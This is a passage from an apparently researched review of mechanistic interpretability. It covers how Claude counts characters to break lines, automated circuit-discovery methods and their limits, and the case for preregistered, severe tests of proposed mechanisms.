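In one of their prompts, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". With a space, the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so Claude starts a new line. In another version the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46, and Claude writes it. The procedure has four steps:

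1. Heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
2. At each line break, the model also records the length of the line that has just ended.
3. Other heads, which the team calls boundary heads, compare the current count with the line width to estimate how many characters remain.
4. Late in the model, this estimate meets the length of the likely next word, and the model predicts a line break if the word is too long.

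The model stores the count as a position on a curve. The team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to lie very close together or stretch over a huge range, and giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without such a large range or so many dimensions.

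The curve also makes it easy to compare the character count with the line width. A boundary head rotates the curve of counts so that, for example, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50. It then attends strongly to the last line break when about five characters remain, whatever the width. The first such head responds much the same to 5 remaining characters as to 17, so the model needs several heads with different offsets to distinguish these cases.

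The tests support this account. Replacing the values in the six dimensions with their average for another count changed whether Claude predicted a line break. Ablating those dimensions substantially worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction, while most of 180 other two-character strings had moderate effects.

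### How the researchers came to see the curve

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching, which "turned out poorly". They didn't know that they had to distinguish the count from the line width, or that the model stores the width only at line breaks. They also looked for the count along a straight line, a mistake that could easily have gone unnoticed because a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count.

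The researchers made progress with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that had 10 million features, and a graph of how the active features influence one another on one prompt. One feature was active about 35 to 55 characters into a line, and another at 45 to 65. The team found ten such overlapping features, which suggested that they were points along a continuous curve. Even then, the features' roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text they had wrapped to known widths.

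Toy models contributed to this discovery. The dictionary relies on the assumptions of the toy model of superposition, and a toy model from 2023 had predicted that such curves would ripple. But the team had no toy-model precedent for the whole procedure, and they needed a method that could find variables they had not thought of.

Researchers who studied how Claude counts the characters in a line later built toy models to explain parts of what they had found. In one, a single head counts characters by using the last line break as an attention sink. Each later token gets a fixed share α of the attention, and the line break gets the rest. If each token contributes its length and the line break contributes zero, the head's output is α times the number of characters. With α = 0.02, tokens of 4, 6 and 3 characters give 0.02 × 13 = 0.26. This works for up to 50 tokens, when the line break's share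 of the attention reaches zero. Claude's heads also use the line break as a sink, but they start counting at different distances from it and combine their outputs.

Later work on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the curve matters in other models. On average, this model missed the right place for a line break by 13.5 characters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports that training the model only to bring its internal counts closer to an ideal helix reduced the error to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. Patching in an ideal shape was not enough to get this benefit, so the training must have changed something else too. The result also doesn't show that Llama has boundary heads.

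### Counting what nobody has found

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, but Sun and colleagues didn't describe its massive activations until five years later. So researchers can overlook an important mechanism in a well-studied model for years, though this case doesn't show how many they are still overlooking. The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Researchers found attention sinks because removing them broke the model, and massive activations stand out in any plot that includes them. Researchers are less likely to have found a mechanism that can be removed without breaking the model and doesn't stand out in plots.

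Ecologists have a method for a similar problem. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ items and have m in common, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Suppose two teams each find 12 mechanisms in a model, and 10 are the same. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is 12 × 12 ÷ 10, or about 14. But if the model has 100 mechanisms and both teams looked only for the 15 that toy models had described, they could easily get the same result. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every mechanism is equally easy to find, and shared toy precedents violate both assumptions. Teams with very different methods would give a better estimate, but they would also have to agree on what counts as one mechanism. That is hard when researchers disagree about how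 closely attention sinks and massive activations are related.

### Other reasons for a late discovery

A mechanism may be missing from toy models because small networks don't have it. Researchers can test this by looking for the mechanism in small networks after finding it in large ones. Gu and colleagues found that 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had an attention sink, meaning that they gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. They also found sinks in a language model with only 14 million parameters, so small size doesn't explain why researchers took so long to study them. But in models that Gu's team trained, sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 steps and disappeared when there was too little training data, so some toy models may well lack them.

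This explanation is more plausible for massive activations. Guo's toy models needed at least three layers to develop them, while the best-known toy transformers have one or two. Even a complete understanding of those smaller networks would have given researchers no reason to expect massive activations.

However, small models can also break lines. A 2023 study by Eric Michaud and colleagues listed this among about 400 skills of a model with 70 million parameters. Researchers could have discovered the mechanism in a small network if that model has boundary heads. If it breaks lines in some other way, even a complete explanation of the small model would not have revealed Claude's procedure.

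The line-breaking mechanism may also have gone undiscovered because few people were interested in line breaks. Researchers could separate neglect from the effect of toy precedents by comparing behaviours that have received similar amounts of study and checking whether those with a toy precedent were explained sooner or more accurately. Attention sinks would be evidence against neglect, since many people had already seen them in attention patterns.

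An experiment could test the effect of a precedent more directly. Researchers would build a network by hand, so that they know its mechanism, and ask two groups to explain it with the same tools and time limit. Only one group would first read about a toy model that does the same task by a different mechanism. If that group missed the real mechanism more often, the precedent would have misled them. Equal failure rates would more likely be due to the tools or the difficulty of the task.

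## Finding circuits without naming the mechanism first

Researchers can try to escape the influence of toy precedents by letting an algorithm search a model for circuits before anyone proposes a mechanism. Papers describe such methods as automated, data-driven or unsupervised, but people still make some or all of these choices:

- the task, such as adding two numbers;
- the dataset, meaning prompts on which the model does the task and often altered prompts for comparison;
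- the components, such as attention heads, neurons or the latents of a sparse autoencoder;
- the number of mechanisms the search can return;
- the interpretation of the result.

A toy-model result can influence the choice of task, the choice of components, and the interpretation of the circuit. For example, someone who knows about induction heads might pick a task with repeated text, treat attention heads as the components, and then recognise the resulting circuit as induction.

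### What ACDC automates

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided the usual search for a circuit into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, with a dataset and a way to measure it, then decide which components to treat as units, and finally patch activations repeatedly to find out which connections matter. The team automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

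ACDC treats the model as a graph whose edges connect its components. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, doing the following for each edge:

1. It replaces the activation that passes along the edge with one from a corrupted prompt, which doesn't call for the behaviour.
2. It measures how much further this moves the output probabilities from those of the intact model.
3. If the change is smaller than a threshold set by the researcher, it removes the edge permanently.

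The edges that ACDC keeps form the circuit. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

This could save a lot of work, but recovering known circuits is a poor test of whether an algorithm can find unfamiliar ones. Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC largely by how well it recovered published circuits, and they warn that those circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack important ones. If an algorithm found a real connection that earlier researchers had missed, this test would count that connection as an error.

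ACDC's rules also limit what it can find. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce an answer. When ACDC patches the first, the second still produces the answer, so ACDC removes the first. Patching the second then changes the answer, so ACDC keeps only the second. The team confirmed this flaw in a tiny hand-built network. ACDC also tended to miss heads that work against the right answer.

ACDC's success also depended on which values it substituted for the network's activations. On two hand-built networks, it did poorly with activations from corrupted prompts but recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros. On a small language model that completes descriptions of computer code, zeros gave far worse results than activations from corrupted prompts. Someone who doesn't already know the circuit has little basis for choosing between the two.

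ACDC has nevertheless helped to explain a behaviour for which researchers had no candidate algorithm. GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In the circuit ACDC returned, information about the name passed through an MLP at the word "is" before reaching the end of the sentence. The researchers then checked that heads in the unablated model attend to the expected words. They still supplied the task, the prompts, the components and the interpretation, but they did not have to guess the route in advance.

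### One circuit from two mechanisms

ACDC and most of its successors return one circuit per dataset. A common approach is to estimate how much each edge affects the answer on each prompt, average these scores over the dataset, and keep the edges with the highest averages. Suppose one edge scores 10 on every addition prompt and 0 on every other prompt, and a second edge does the same for a different task. In an even mix of the two tasks, both edges average 5. An edge that scores 1 on every prompt averages only 1. The circuit will therefore include the first two edges, although no prompt uses both.

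Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by deliberately mixing tasks. One mixture combined addition with entity binding, in which a model reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then must name the object in one of the boxes. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits made of the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Negative faithfulness means the circuit did worse than a model with everything ablated.

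| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, which suggests that Llama uses different mechanisms for the two. Yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. It shares 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its high scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

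The mixture doesn't have to be even. In GPT-2, when 30% of the prompts involved indirect objects and the rest involved repeated sequences, the circuit was 88% as faithful on indirect objects as a dedicated circuit.

Rai and colleagues found the effect in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tested with their main method of scoring edges, and in seven of nine with a cruder method. One exception was addition paired with entity binding, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Averaging can therefore hide a second mechanism or leave it out of the circuit.

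### Variants of a single task

Researchers rarely mix addition prompts with boxes prompts by accident, but they may group prompts that use different mechanisms into one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of label. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the first variant's circuit was about as faithful on the second variant as the second's own circuit, allowing for random variation in the test prompts.

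Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read lists of eight boxes and answered questions about one of them. On questions about the last box, the circuit for that box had a faithfulness of 0.93, while the circuit for the first box scored 0.27. On questions about the first box, the circuit for the last box did better than the first box's own circuit.

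A one-way result could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Three of them, one in each model, paired the indirect-object task with a version that replaced names with labels such as "Person X". In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the circuit for labels. The circuit for labels scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the circuit for names.

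These totals need some caution because they mostly describe one task, entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. One of the seven failures was also narrow, with a shortfall in one direction of 5.9 percentage points against a margin of 5.3. The margin accounts only for the choice of test prompts, but the choice of discovery prompts matters too. When the team split a variant's prompts in half and found a circuit from each half, the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.58 (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit). The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Judged by their edges, most one-way pairs look no more different than pairs that transferred both ways.

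Circuits can also share core features while differing in their details, so researchers can't count mechanisms by counting distinct circuits. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how a model comes to encode concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using 100 prompts for each concept. The circuits varied from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the encoding appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

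### Grouping the examples first

Rai and colleagues propose to divide the examples into groups before looking for circuits, so that averaging doesn't merge different mechanisms. Their version of this idea, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

1. Score every edge on every example. GPT-2 has about 32,000 edges and Llama about a million.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and ignore the rest.
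3. Compress each example's list of marked edges to 20 numbers.
4. Group examples with similar numbers. A statistical rule sets how many groups there are, by comparing how compact they are with groups made from random data.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The algorithm is not given task labels, but on mixtures of different tasks it still produced groups that each contained a single task, in all three models. In GPT-2, it divided indirect-object prompts and repeated sequences into seven groups. Circuits from the sequence groups were faithful on sequences but had faithfulness close to zero on almost all indirect-object prompts, and the reverse held for circuits from the indirect-object groups. When the team divided the same prompts at random, every circuit worked on both tasks, so the separation came from the attribution scores and not merely from splitting the data.

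Three of the seven groups contained only repeated sequences, though. In GPT-2, all variants of that task had transferred to one another in both directions, so the algorithm probably split one mechanism into three groups.

This problem was worse within tasks. On sets of two or three variants, the statistical rule typically chose about ten groups, so the team set the number of groups to the number of variants. With that number fixed, the algorithm largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. The circuits showed a clear division in four of the seven and a weaker one in a fifth, while random groups showed a division in two. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. So the method works best where the differences are large, and it would be less useful than these results suggest to researchers who don't know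 how many mechanisms to expect.

Random groups are also a limited control. Prompts about "Mary" and prompts about "Person X" contain different words, and a model may process different words through different edges early on even if it later treats them the same way. A comparison with groups based only on wording would help distinguish this effect from a difference in mechanism.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over prompts. Without using corrupted prompts, they look for the parts of earlier components' outputs that cause a head to attend where it does. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2's circuits clustered by the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's depended more on small changes in wording. The heads also received different information in different clusters.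 Averaging over all the prompts would have hidden these differences, but the researchers could look for them only because they had chosen to revisit this well-known task.

### Searches that start without a task

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm to choose the behaviours too. They took passages from a large collection of text and kept the places where Pythia-70M confidently predicted the right next token. They grouped these places by what happened inside the model, following the 2023 study by Eric Michaud and colleagues that had listed line-breaking among a small model's skills. They then searched for a circuit of sparse autoencoder latents for each group and found thousands of circuits.

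A known mechanism influenced even this search. Small models are very good at completing repeated text, so the team left out every example in which the last token and its successor had already appeared together. This was a sensible way to keep induction from dominating the results, but it required the team to know about induction beforehand.

Induction still appeared in one group, where the model continues numbered lists such as "Chapter 1 ... Chapter 2 ... Chapter 3 ... Chapter" with "4". The filter does not remove this example because "Chapter 4" has not appeared before. The circuit contained both general features for counting upwards and several narrow induction features, although the group looked like one behaviour. One of the induction features detects that "3" followed the same word earlier, and a later feature turns the 3 into a 4.

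Another group contained places where the next word is "to", and its circuit also combined two mechanisms. One responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and the other responds to the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". Marks and colleagues discovered both mixtures by reading the circuits, which is encouraging, but nobody has read most of the thousands of other circuits as closely. Marks and colleagues call evaluating these groups and circuits an important open problem.

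In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) searched for recurring attention patterns in StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They treated each pattern as an image and trained a network to fill in hidden parts of 72 million such images. They then used the network's internal representations to group the patterns of each attention head.

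The team trained the network on random places in Java files but chose 11 tasks for the grouping, most of them based on circuits that earlier studies had reported. Some groups showed diagonal lines that resembled induction heads, and others showed vertical lines where many positions attend to the same token. The team also found square patterns that they believe nobody had documented. The squares did not appear when the input was random tokens, which suggests they reflect something about the code. They might reflect a computation or simply mirror how code divides into blocks.

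Katzy and colleagues say that their method identifies patterns but does not explain mechanisms. Still, a classifier given only the group that each head's pattern belonged to was 55 to 70% accurate at predicting whether the model's next prediction was right, compared with 50% for guessing. The team then ablated heads that mattered most to the classifier. In the best case, this corrected 271 more predictions than it spoiled, out of 2,000. That is evidence that these heads matter, but it doesn't show what the squares are for.

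In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to do much of the interpretation. An attribution graph records how a model's active features influence one another on one prompt, and labeling one by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Their system labels a small graph for about five cents. They ran it on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another language model rate how interesting the graphs were, and reviewed ten themselves, two of which seemed interesting.

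In one of these, Gemma-2-2B completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "of the Flathead River". The team suggests that the model was planning ahead, but the features may only reflect that "North Fork" is usually the name of a river.

### What researchers still supply

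| Work | Task | Text | Components | Number of mechanisms | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | Researchers choose | Prompts written for the task | Usually heads and MLPs | One per dataset | Researchers |
| Rai and colleagues | Researchers choose | Prompts written for the task | Heads and MLPs | Statistical rule, or researchers | Researchers |
| Marks and colleagues | Algorithm groups behaviours | General text without exact repetition | Sparse autoencoder latents | Depends on the grouping | Researchers |
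| Katzy and colleagues | Researchers choose 11 | Java code | Attention patterns | Algorithm groups patterns | Researchers |
| Patel and colleagues | None | Filtered Wikipedia snippets | Features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder | Language model groups features | Language model, then researchers |

Sceptics can object that these methods only replace assumptions about the mechanism with assumptions about the search. For example, the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that causes always come earlier in the computation than their effects, and the paper acknowledges that some of the resulting paths appear to run from effect to cause. The circuits it finds also include spurious links, such as one between words ending in "-self" and the concept of hunger and thirst.

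Rai and colleagues accept that their groups are meaningful only if the edge scores reflect what the model does. In response, they treat each group as a hypothesis and test it by checking which examples its circuit works on. They add that other researchers could group the examples differently and keep the rest of the procedure. This is a good defence of the approach, but the test uses circuits from the same scoring method, so it can't reveal a mechanism that method misses.

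Another objection is that a group of examples or features explains nothing until somebody labels it, and people tend to label things with concepts they already know. Rai and colleagues concede that characterising a group is a separate problem, which they leave to future work, and that some groups may have no description people can understand.

Several teams are trying to automate the labelling. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features so that there is less to label. *ADAG* (2026) writes descriptions automatically, but its researchers still fixed the number of groups at 64. Patel and colleagues had a language model match features to the descriptions of their groups. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups and 67% for human groups of roughly the same size. This shows that the automatic groups are coherent, but they can still be too broad.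 On arithmetic, the system's labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

### Whether any search found something new

The best candidates for circuits found without naming the mechanism first are GPT-2's route for gendered pronouns and the two ways Pythia-70M predicts "to". Researchers didn't need a toy model to know what to look for in either case. Both findings are modest, because people chose the pronoun task and grammarians had long distinguished the two uses of "to", though a model didn't have to treat them separately. The square attention patterns may be more surprising, but they are not yet a mechanism.

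The line-breaking procedure in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a more substantial discovery than any of these. The researchers who found it also relied on automatically learned features, but they chose which behaviour to study.

A search can also find a new mechanism without anyone noticing. Patel and colleagues wrote the criteria for an interesting graph by hand and used them to choose which 10 of the 1,000 graphs to read. One of the two graphs they singled out seemed to show planning, which researchers had already reported in models that write rhyming poetry. If one of the 990 unread graphs contained a mechanism unlike anything in the literature, the criteria may well have ranked it too low for anyone to read.

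## Predictions fixed in advance and the reporting of null results

Even when an algorithm finds a circuit, people have to decide what the circuit does, and an earlier toy-model result can influence that decision. Researchers can guard against this by writing down what their explanation predicts, and which result would refute it, before they test it. If they also publish the searches that found nothing, readers can judge how common a mechanism is.

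### Severe tests

A severe test is one that a proposed mechanism would probably fail if it were wrong. For example, measuring gradient symmetricity is a more severe test of the Clock algorithm than looking for circles, because Pizza networks also have circles. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) recommend severe tests to interpretability researchers in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists have long had to infer mechanisms from incomplete measurements of the brain, and some have begun to ask how likely their methods are to show that a mechanism is absent.

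Vilas and colleagues advise researchers to check that an untrained model would give a different result and that no other plausible mechanism would produce the same one. They also suggest trying the method on systems whose design is known. The evidence that GPT models learn from prompts by gradient descent looked much weaker after another team tried the untrained-model check.

Recording a prediction in advance stops a team from changing it afterwards, but doesn't make the test severe. A team could predict that it will find the months on a circle, find them, and learn almost nothing about how the model adds.

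### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Two explanations can fit all the familiar data and still predict different results on new data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a model's treatment of gender might depend on gender itself or on the profession mentioned. Both explanations are reproducible, and researchers can choose between them only by testing unfamiliar inputs for which their predictions differ.

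Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict from attention patterns how models would behave on unseen data. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In every training example, two rules gave the same answer. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so no bracket may close before it has opened. The string "())(" satisfies the first rule but not the second.

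All the models learned the training task almost perfectly, but they gave different answers on strings like this one. Most followed one of the two rules, and a few used only the first bracket. The team then looked for attention heads that tracked the positions in ordinary strings where more brackets had closed than opened. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. This held separately for models with two and three layers, and predictions that used the attention patterns were better than those based on the training settings alone.

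But some of these heads did not help the models follow the rule. The team made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removed the patterns. Models with one type of tracking head then followed the nesting rule less well, as expected, while models with the other, more common type followed it better. In another experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would apply to new sentences, but ablating the heads with this pattern left the model's behaviour essentially unchanged.

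A researcher can correctly predict a model's behaviour from a component that doesn't produce it. For example, a type of attention head familiar from toy models may accompany an ability without causing it, as induction heads seem to do in some few-shot tasks.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to much larger models. It describes a competition in which entrants get a model, an olympiad mathematics problem that the model has solved, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will fail on most of the altered versions. To create these versions, the organisers write each solution as a short program, so they can change the side lengths of a triangle, for example, and compute the new answer.

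The plan includes 30 unpublished test problems and at least eight models, which gives about 240 cases. In early trials on a model with 8 billion parameters, a probe of its activations predicted the outcome 58% of the time (±7.5 points) and a classifier based on its confidence did so 69% of the time (±10 points), compared with 50% for guessing.

Entrants in the competition gain nothing by finding a familiar mechanism unless it improves their predictions. But an entry can also win without explaining anything, and the better of the two baselines relied on confidence. The competition is a good test of whether internal measurements are useful, but a severe test of a mechanism also needs a rival explanation that makes a different prediction.

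### A protocol for adding months

Suppose a team wants to test whether a language model adds months on a circle of twelve. The rival hypothesis is that it adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum into a month. "One month after January" and "six months after August" are both February, but the sums are 2 and 14. If the model uses only the circle, its state after adding should be the same for both questions.

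The team could use the questions from Feucht and colleagues, who combined the twelve months with counts from one to twenty-four. Llama-3.1-8B answered 188 of these 288 questions (65.3%) correctly, which is enough for a test. The numbers in the protocol below are invented for illustration.

| Item | Recorded before the test |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The model adds months on a circle of twelve |
| Rival | The model adds ordinary numbers and converts the sum |
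| Questions | 50 pairs with the same answer and sums 12 apart, all answered correctly |
| Intervention | Copy the part of the state that holds the answer into "20+30=" |
| Circle predicts | The same number for both questions in a pair, other than 50 |
| Rival predicts | The two sums, such as 2 and 14 |
| Threshold | A prediction passes if it holds for at least 35 pairs; otherwise the result is undecided |
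| Check that copying works | Copying between month questions gives the expected month in at least 45 of 50 cases |
| Check for accidental effects | Copying random directions gives the rival's sums for at most 5 pairs |

The team would first use other questions to find the relevant part of the state. It would choose "20+30=" because no month question has a sum above 36, so an output of 50 would mean the copied state had no effect. Without this precaution, a failed intervention would give 50 for both questions and look like evidence for the circle.

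The second check follows *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which compares the effect of each patch with the effects of two controls. One control patches randomly chosen heads outside the circuit, and the other patches in activations from prompts with the same form but different tokens. An effect counts only if it is larger than those of both controls.

This protocol yields a more precise prediction for the rival hypothesis than for the circle hypothesis. If the model used a circle, the parts of it that handle addition might be unable to use the copied state, and the output could be anything. The team would then have to call the result inconclusive and design another test.

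When Feucht and colleagues copied states from month questions into addition problems, Llama usually gave the ordinary sum, sometimes with an unexpected extra 100. Under the rule above, a pair that gave 2 and 114 would support neither hypothesis. The team could still report the extra 100 as a discovery, but not as a successful prediction. Someone who favours the circle could also suggest that the model counts full turns, but that explanation of 2 and 14 would need a new test because it was proposed after the fact.

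### Arguments for and against preregistration

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, with a time stamp, before the study begins. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) recommend it for research on language technology. They found only four papers in that field that mentioned it. Preregistration would let readers tell which results the researchers had predicted and which they had noticed along the way.

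Fixing predictions in advance matters because small choices can change a result dramatically. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that can predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a social media post will be shared at least ten times, yet explains only about 35% of the variance in the number of shares. Someone who tried both measures could publish only the more favorable one. Interpretability researchers have similar choices among layers, prompts and measures.

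*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) raises several objections, including that most language research uses existing datasets, so a researcher can see the results before registering a "prediction". This problem is also serious in interpretability, because anyone can download an open model, run a patching experiment and register the result as a prediction an hour later.

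They also argue that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. One success is enough to show that a technique can help, but showing that it never helps would require testing every possible version. This is a good reason to be wary of claims like "Llama has no circle of months". The argument applies less to a protocol that names the intervention and the expected output, because if that specific prediction fails, the result is informative even if other versions of the hypothesis survive.

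Another worry is that preregistration would encourage safe, incremental ideas. Søgaard and colleagues would therefore require it only for research where mistakes have serious consequences, such as medical or legal applications. They think other researchers can quickly correct mistakes in the remaining areas. In interpretability, correction has sometimes been slow. About three years passed between the proposal that induction heads might explain most in-context learning and Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of induction heads with function vector heads.

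Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept that researchers often get their best hypotheses by looking at data. They propose exploring first and then preregistering a test on new data. This would suit research that starts from toy models, since researchers can form a hypothesis using the toy model and test it on new data from the large model.

Preregistration doesn't guarantee that anyone will publish the result. Registered reports address this by having reviewers judge the plan before there are any results. If they accept the plan and the researchers follow it, the journal publishes the study whatever the results.

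Hofman and colleagues also watched six doctoral students in machine learning use a preregistration form. In 90-minute sessions, the students planned and built a model to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Five saw benefits in the form, and four said it would discourage people from choosing outcomes or measures after seeing the results. Their complaints included the extra time and loss of flexibility.

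The students then had to imagine that their model had done worse than expected on the test data. Half described plans that reused the same test data, which would make the final accuracy misleading unless they reported the reuse. Six volunteers from one department can't show whether preregistration improves research, but their answers suggest that people can fill in the form and still miss its purpose.

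### Preregistering for a model not yet released

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their method on current models, register it, and run the deciding test on the first eligible model released afterwards. Researchers can't try the method on that model before registering because it doesn't exist yet. They also have to define in advance which models are eligible, since otherwise they could wait for one that gives the answer they want.

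The proposal concerns studies that use language models to label data. The team tested it on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models classified peer reviews from 2020 by whether AI had written them. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days to identify the day with fewer calories. The team used 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings.

A combination that produced a false effect in one model usually did not produce it in the next. The false effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the team's own preregistered test, it disappeared in 6 of 7.

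For diaries, 73% of the false effects disappeared on repetition, only slightly more than the roughly 69% expected by chance. The team counted a false effect if a model picked the second day at least 53% of the time, usually out of 100 diaries. Coin flips would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time and fall short the other 69%. The protocol still protects against chance findings, but part of the protection comes from repeating the test rather than from using a new model.

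Interpretability researchers could adopt the same approach, with some changes. Those outside the companies that build the models would need a new model whose weights they can download, so they might wait longer than the average of 14.5 days that Thomas and colleagues calculated for chat models from four companies. A failed prediction would also be ambiguous, because the new model might use a different mechanism even if the original finding was correct. Researchers should therefore state in the registration which models the claim covers.

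### Interpretability studies that have fixed predictions in advance

Several interpretability studies from 2026 used some form of preregistration. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tests whether models hold intermediate values while solving mathematics problems, and labels each analysis as preregistered, post hoc, exploratory or a pilot. It fixed its thresholds in a commit, a saved version of the project's files, before running the preregistered tests. One improvement in accuracy was 6.4 percentage points, short of the required 8.25, so the paper calls it "unclear". Without the threshold, the team could have presented the same improvement as a success.

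*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares representations across models, lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome, including the failures. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) registered two sets of follow-up analyses and added the outcomes without editing the original rules. It also reports where it departed from its plans.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) bears most directly on the concern about toy models because it moves from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70M. It set numerical thresholds before the analysis and credits three of its most useful results to clear failures. For example, a common shortcut for estimating patching effects gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects late in training.

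A commit in a team's own repository is weaker evidence of when a prediction was made than an entry in a public registry, because the team controls the repository. But it is better than no record. Hofman and colleagues suggest a similar method as a low-effort way to preregister.

Automated research can enforce the same order of work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs AI agents to write down the expected result of each causal experiment before running it. If the hypothesis fails, the agent forms a new one. Revising the hypothesis is sensible, but repeated attempts raise the risk of a false success. If each wrong hypothesis has a 20% chance of passing, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will pass. A report that mentions only the last attempt would hide this risk.

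### A published failure: Fact Finding

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) investigated how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. The model has to combine an athlete's first and last names, because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan played basketball but someone named Michael Duncan may not have. The team narrowed this step down to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, which could identify the sport 86% of the time on a filtered set of names.

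They then tested two candidate algorithms:

- **Single-step detokenization.** Individual neurons recognise a full name in one step and produce everything the model knows about that person.
- **Hash and lookup.** Early layers turn each name into a code unlike that of any other name, even one that shares a surname. Later layers look up the sport that belongs to the code.

Google DeepMind's account of the experiments gives a prediction and a result for each.

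| Candidate | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | The five layers work separately | Cutting the paths between layers clearly reduced performance |
| Single step | The same neurons matter for every fact about a person | For most pairs of nine facts about Michael Jordan, different neurons mattered |
| Single step | The neurons that pass on the sport combine the names themselves | Typically, only about 23% of the combining happened in these neurons |
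| Hash and lookup | Early layers reveal nothing about the sport | A probe for the sport improved gradually from layer to layer |
| Hash and lookup | Early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Known names produced larger outputs |
| Hash and lookup | Early layers stop treating a name as the sum of its parts | Most layers went 60 to 70% of the way |

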